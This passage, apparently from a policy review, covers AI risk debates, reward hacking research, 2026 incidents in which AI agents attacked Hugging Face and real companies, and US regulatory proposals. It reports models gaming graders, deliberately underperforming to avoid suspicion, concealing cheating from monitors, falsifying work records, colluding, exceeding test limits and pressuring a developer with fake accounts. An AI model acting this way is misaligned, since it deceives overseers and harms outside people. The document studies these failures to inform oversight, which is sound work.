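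Kapoor and Narayanan later defined the policies they oppose more precisely in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 was only partly extraordinary by these tests. It acted on predicted harm, but a legislature debated and passed it. It placed duties on developers for other people's crimes, but it also made them answer for what their own models do, which is hard to describe as a burden on people who are not responsible.

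"AI as Normal Technology" does not oppose all rules on developers. It supports required transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government, and argues that these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. SB 53 includes most of these measures. The paper disagrees with supporters of SB 1047 mainly about whether developers should have a duty to hold back a dangerous model.

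### Replies to the normal-technology view

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Its policy advice is still similar to the original essay's, since it warns against slowing defenders while adversaries speed up. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the original essay's argument does not apply to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

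A more serious difficulty is that the speed limits apply mostly outside the companies that build AI. A hospital must retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator before it uses a new model, but a developer can use the same model on its own code the day it is ready, without anyone's permission. If the danger comes from AI that helps build its successors, slow adoption in the rest of the economy offers little protection.

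Winter and Bullock also oppose heavy regulation for now, but they think people who would leave everything to the market tacitly assume AI will never become very powerful. Many libertarians complain, with some reason, that governments overregulated nuclear power, but none of them would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI gains comparable military uses, they argue, government will step in, and it will likely do so clumsily if it is unprepared.

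Winter and Bullock propose building the institutions first. Governments would collect reports from developers, then arrange audits to check them, hire technical staff, set up secure channels between agencies and allies, and let a regulator update the definition of a frontier model. Rules could take effect only when a specified event occurred. They would spend almost without limit on this preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted.

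Suppose an agency takes three years and \$3 billion to build, and clear evidence of danger arrives only one year before the danger itself. A government that waits for the evidence will be two years late. If being late would cost the public \$100 billion, starting now is worthwhile when the chance of needing the agency is above 3%. The calculation leaves out the harm a bad agency might do. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a power to approve models would keep expanding. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software as a threat to law enforcement, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

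Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor risks but did not regulate frontier development, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. The institute gave the government people who can test frontier models, which few other governments had. However, it depends on developers' cooperation for access and has no power to stop a release.

### How the forecasts fared through 2026

The economic forecast has held up well so far. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May 2026 that even the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their view of AI's risks, agreed with them about jobs. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate. In November the blogger leevinsel (2026) described the adoption of generative AI as "boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

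Software is a harder test of the essay's theory because AI has advanced so far there. In 2025 the essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Narayanan wrote that by September 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. These companies were releasing software moderately faster, but they still needed engineers and had not clearly made their products better for users. AI therefore took over writing code faster than the essay suggested, but the consequences were closer to what its theory predicts.

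The essay was less successful on the pace of progress in AI itself, suggesting that benchmarks had made people too optimistic about progress in methods. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. The best-known rival forecast, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote that forecast, found that progress was fast by almost any other standard but was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

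Fast progress in AI capabilities does not refute the theory that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* not to adopt their view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, and an impressive model is no stronger evidence against it. This also makes the theory harder to test. Their most specific predictions were that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even these are hard to grade, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not specify how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

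Kapoor and Narayanan's view of misuse has shifted. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical. A month later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI might upset the balance between attack and defense, leaving hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help briefly. They also stressed that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change their habits, so the argument about slow adoption never applied to misuse.

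Governments have done little to build resilience, which is their alternative to restriction. They blame a federal government that struggles to pass laws, fund programs and coordinate agencies. But this is also a problem for their own proposal, because resilience requires many agencies, companies and local governments to act well together. A rule on frontier developers requires one regulator to supervise a few firms, so if government is incompetent, it is not obvious that resilience will go better.

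The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement. The essay discussed it in a few sentences and predicted that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, occurred. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a new research organization that will look for early warnings of recursive self-improvement, among other things.

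The evidence so far is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one, with AI assistance accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the work, withheld the most useful evidence from the public version. Open-ended research remains harder for AI. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement. The test covered only one method, and newer models may do better.

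Narayanan still expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research, and considers this essential for keeping control. But he now writes that a closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, could break that control and would be a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. In 2025 he and Kapoor had approved of regulators' emphasis on the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency. A rule against a closed loop would regulate development. To enforce it, a government would need inspectors who can tell how much of a developer's research people still direct, and few governments have begun to train any.

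## What tests and incidents showed about AI models, 2025 and 2026

By 2026 researchers could check Russell's argument about misspecified objectives against frontier models, which often work for hours or days without supervision.

When a model does harm while trying to score well, the developer may have rewarded something it did not want, and the model did it, as in Russell's argument. But the model may instead have learned a goal other than the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Russell's argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies to machines that pursue the objective they are given. The test may also have been faulty, because the task was impossible or the instructions gave the model false information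 about its surroundings. These faults need different remedies, since repairing a test does not correct a bad goal, and several of them can contribute to one incident.

### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking is common in coding, where an automatic check usually decides whether work passes. A model can write code that recognizes the check and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

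Penalizing models for cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized models whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. The penalty was itself a misspecified objective because it rewarded reasoning that looked innocent.

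These cases show models exploiting a bad score, but not whether a high score was their goal. A model whose goal is to help behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the score rewards helping. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety lab) and OpenAI found a way to tell the two goals apart. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that taught it skills but included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

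| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on the grader's perceived preferences. Harmless choices of coding style showed the same trend on average. Later versions favored the grader more over users or OpenAI's leaders, but their choices between users, leaders and an invented European law changed comparatively little. In a separate open-weight model, training on reward hacking raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

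This is good evidence for Russell's assumption that training on a score tends to produce a machine that pursues the score. It doesn't show how often released models do so, because the o3 versions lacked safety training and the experiment covered only coding. But a better scoring method may not remove the tendency. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as an honest one, so training doesn't correct it, and it may behave differently when nobody is grading.

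### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened, and was written by two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw, and the instructions ruled out other routes. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets could not be exploited that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organized joint projects to deceive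 the automatic scorer, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Those agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, with its safeguards against hacking turned off for the test.

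Much of this behavior fits the idea that the score rewarded the wrong thing. The agents were trying to pass, and the impossible task could not be passed honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret data without using the specified flaw, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they wrongly expected the scorer to also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to falsify that record. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small trials. The expectation of a stricter check led agents to tamper with the evidence, even though stricter checking is the usual remedy for reward hacking.

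Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. The pursuit of their own scores does not easily explain this sacrifice, although some of them thought they had already lost their chance of passing. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training taught them to help other agents even with cheating, they had learned a goal other than raising their own scores. METR could not determine whether it did, because its investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

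The test was also faulty because it set an impossible task, and an agent has much less reason to look for a way to cheat when its task is solvable. But real work includes impossible tasks too, and an agent that responds to one by attacking another company is unsafe even if someone else made the original mistake.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and later found a fourth. Anthropic analyzed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

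In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, 15 systems installed it, and the model then reached a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise.

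By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted evidence about whether the system was real in a way that let it continue. The company had at first favored the obvious explanation, a faulty test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later thought it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to recognize a real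 system.

Anthropic could not find a single cause. The biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the score was not directly rewarding it. The evidence that a wrong score can cause the wider recklessness is stronger. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran eight of its production models in it. None of them carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack carried it out in 38% of runs. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore make it more willing to attack an outsider later. Ordinary training rewards cheating only by accident, so its effect may be much smaller.

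Newer models took severely harmful actions in fewer runs of Anthropic's simulated versions of the hacking exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These rates are poor estimates of behavior in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

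In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, so what followed is harder to blame on a configuration error. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are in a test.

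### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents encouraged one another, so a test of a single agent might have missed the danger. Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, measured this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the basic version, each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests, and an agent could report the fault instead.

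When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents also cheated without one. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% cheated in the first round, apparently because they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence from the instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated, and when he gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 did.

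Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When a team had one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In networks of 256 agents, a single planted cheater was enough for the share of cheats to grow from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

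Russell's argument explains only part of this. The faulty test rewarded cheating from the start, so a machine that only maximized its score should have cheated even when alone. Most of these agents followed the rule until something suggested that breaking it was acceptable. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Developers can apparently train models to resist this pressure, at least on programming problems with one obvious fault.

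A regulator that tested only single agents would have measured the 7% but not the 94%. This would be true even if it tested the exact model the developer released, because the model's weights were the same in both conditions.

### How close this comes to catastrophe

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, and as of July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its models' misalignment causing one as low. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason offers little assurance about the safety of more capable successors. They also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"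 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Skeptics have good reasons not to read too much into the incidents. Constellation Research's analysts point out in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have hacked anyone without prompting, and one of them mocked Anthropic's disclosure as a boast. The developers had asked the models to hack something and switched off safeguards that customers would normally encounter. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the OpenAI case more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

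Better containment is worth having, but it does not answer Russell's worry. People contain a machine because they are not sure how it will behave, and in these cases the containment failed and the models behaved badly. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers, not just these two.

Contrived tests may also understate bad behavior, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made this point in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that models already adjust their behavior to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

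Christiano mainly warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He argued, much as Russell does, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

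The evidence supports that premise much better than it supports the 10% figure. Højmark and colleagues found that training pushed a model toward its grader, and the Hugging Face agents went to great lengths to get a passing grade, but not to gain control over people. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task. A takeover would require far more capable models with faults that developers fail to correct. Newer models' better results give some reason to expect that developers will correct such faults, though the results are hard to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested.

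Christiano's judgment still deserves some weight, partly because he has changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. His forecast is also compatible with METR's low rating, because METR was judging the models of July 2026 and he was talking about those of the following three years. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens with each generation unless better training or safeguards replace it.

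### Who found the problems and what outsiders could check

OpenAI had warnings before the main attack. In late June, agents gained administrator control of an internal system and were already leaving messages for one another. On July 4, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw, wiped the messages and approved a restart on July 7. By the next day, agents were communicating again.

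Anthropic's problems went unnoticed for longer. The earliest of its four incidents dates from January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, while collecting records to share with METR. It had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. However, it then searched about 481 million records, published what it found and corrected its own first account. No law required it to do this in such detail.

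| Problem | Who found it | Who reported it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13; OpenAI investigated | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI made a disclosure on July 21 | METR and Redwood studied about 1,300 records at OpenAI's invitation |
| Claude's four break-ins | Anthropic, by searching its own records | Anthropic, in July and September | Anthropic published one full record and promised METR wide access |
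| Mythos 5's actions in the British test | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, on August 4 | The institute had run the test itself |
| o3's growing attention to its grader | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Both, in a joint paper | Apollo worked with OpenAI on versions that OpenAI had not released |
| Cheating among teams of agents | Vaid | Vaid | Other researchers can repeat it with released models |

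Outsiders could work freely with publicly available models but depended on the developer for everything else. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators had six days on site. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators could not question the model that had done most of the damage. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that these agents had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

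METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it says it was aware while writing the report that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face that pressure.

Access to Anthropic also had limits. The October review rested entirely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The company granted much broader access in November for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It withheld the most useful evidence from the public version, saying the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a government inspector could have read the evidence without publishing it.

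OpenAI has used the European Union's reporting procedure for a different incident, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, but the United States has no equivalent federal law. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had OpenAI's consent.

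## Calls for binding rules and the government response, 2026

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, saying the federal government should make such rules. In June 2026 it told Congress which federal rules it wanted, and Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. Both companies now favored mandatory tests of frontier models. By early December, the White House had obtained voluntary promises from six companies, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

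### Why disclosure no longer seemed enough

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had until then asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would give legislators the evidence to write precise rules later. Anthropic therefore supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315.

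Amodei changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of software flaws by April. He took it as proof that AI models now mattered to national security, and thought that biological risks and loss of control might come next. He had planned to start with disclosure and regulate once the danger became clearer, which is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma. But this works only if legislators act soon after the evidence appears, and Amodei worried that policy was already at least a year behind the technology.

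Mythos also changed minds in Washington. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and had dealt with AI safety mostly by trying to preempt state laws. After April, its officials began to speak and act differently.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer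 could release the model without the evaluation.

This requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing, as Khan (2026) points out in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Suppose the law allows 60 days, an evaluation takes one team all 60, and CAISI has three teams. If five developers submit models in the same week, two of them can release theirs untested. A developer that feared a bad result would have a reason to submit when CAISI was busy.

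OpenAI also wanted yearly outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, security rules for unreleased models, and liability for severe harm without blanket exemptions. Certified outsiders would regularly measure how far AI was automating its own development, a trend OpenAI thought might become the defining governance problem of the coming decade. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that the public could lose the state rules years before the federal ones worked, because Congress can cancel state laws at once but there is no agreed way yet to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

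Amodei wanted the government to be able to say no. He modeled his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The law would need safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The government could run the tests itself or license and inspect private testers. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

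Both companies accepted that advanced AI could do very large harm and that developers acting alone would not reliably prevent it. They disagreed about how much government action would help. OpenAI trusted officials to inform the decision, while Amodei trusted them to make it, within limits. Both plans applied during development through security rules and measurements of automated research, although the main test in OpenAI's plan came just before public release. Amodei wanted rules for dangers that had begun to appear. He thought the most powerful systems might soon resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airplanes and might then need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

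### The case for pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They wanted Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that deliberate pacing of automated AI development would require, so that governments could slow AI down if they decided to. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A House bill written in response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. Both the statement and the bill are based on the premise that governments must prepare before harm appears, but neither would restrict any developer.

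In September Amodei called for the slowdown itself and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's judgment, and the actual attack did little economic harm. His forecast can be checked in September 2027, when the 12 months end.

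Faster AI research might justify a limit on developers if they could otherwise build a model before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose safety researchers need 24 months to learn how to control a certain kind of model, and developers need 30 months to build it. If AI makes capability research twice as fast, the model arrives in 15 months, nine months before the safety work is finished. AI can help safety researchers too, and if it made their work at least 1.6 times as fast, they would finish in time without a limit on developers.

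The case for pacing depends on AI speeding up capability research more than safety research. This is likely, because AI helps most where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs faster or a test score rises. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model will behave well when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.

The time gained also has to be useful. Amodei thinks extra time would be useful now because current models can act on their own, cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these faults directly. Trying to do so in 2023, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk. No one has measured how large the reduction would be. In Gan's economic models, delay achieves little unless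 developers put the time into safety research.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods and its promises as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

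Evaluators come first because a company cannot safely keep to a limit unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. The second step needs government support because competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, makes some forms of coordination difficult.

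A common limit would also protect the lead of whichever company is ahead, so it matters who sets it. OpenAI had written in June that countries should decide the pace of AI democratically, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. Its blueprint went further on this point than Amodei's June essay, which did not propose a limit on pace.

In November Amodei turned his plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The last two would let a government restrain developers even when every existing model had passed its tests. Amodei thus accepted all five claims in a strong form, though he still opposed a pause. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends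 on how carefully people build it.

### The June order and the September accord

President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The details are secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, which they described as a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

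The review may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a law requiring official approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, the United States already has something close to licensing, under criteria the public cannot read. Keeping the criteria secret makes it hard to detect favoritism, the abuse Amodei wanted the law to guard against.

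Pressure for binding rules grew in September. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He wanted to require independent monitors inside every AI company. On September 16, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory audits and government safety standards. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how open to be.

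The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he wanted the government to use. (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with it.) The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that a company should set up:

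| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who run the controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work |
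| 4 | An independent committee of the company's board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes the problems |

These layers address real weaknesses. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed from January to August, and an internal team that regularly checked the monitoring might have found it sooner. The outside auditor also improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which nobody was assigned to check. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so the board can still choose to release a risky model.

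The accord has no legal force. Its signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord reflects the view that AI can be dangerous and that controls must begin during training, but not that developers need a government to make them act safely. Yet leaders of two signatory companies had been asking for binding rules since June.

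A White House body called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The deadline makes the third layer easier to check, because a company will either have an auditor by then or not. But the accord creates no legal requirement, so a company that missed the deadline would only be breaking a promise. Hiring an auditor also does not settle what the auditor may see or who will learn the results.

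### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said the bill contained the proposals it had advocated since June. The draft would give the government the power to block models, as Amodei's essay had proposed, but would make that power very hard to use.

Under the draft, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than \$1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent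 risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

The department would then have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft bill did not mention the harm that might follow from refusing it. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also preempt state laws such as SB 53 and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

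There is a good argument for involving a court. Hashim writes that the administration had targeted Anthropic, and any company in that position would want a judge to check an official who could halt its business. The requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to defend. If tests showed a 2% chance that a model would escape control within a year and kill thousands of people, the danger would be very serious, but a judge might well decide it was not imminent. So the draft lets the government act before the harm appears, but perhaps only shortly before.

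Hashim also praised the draft for handling security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the main House bill of the time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the leak, some safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. A month later, Amodei published his five principles, two of which would restrain developers much more than the draft would.

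### Three bills in Congress

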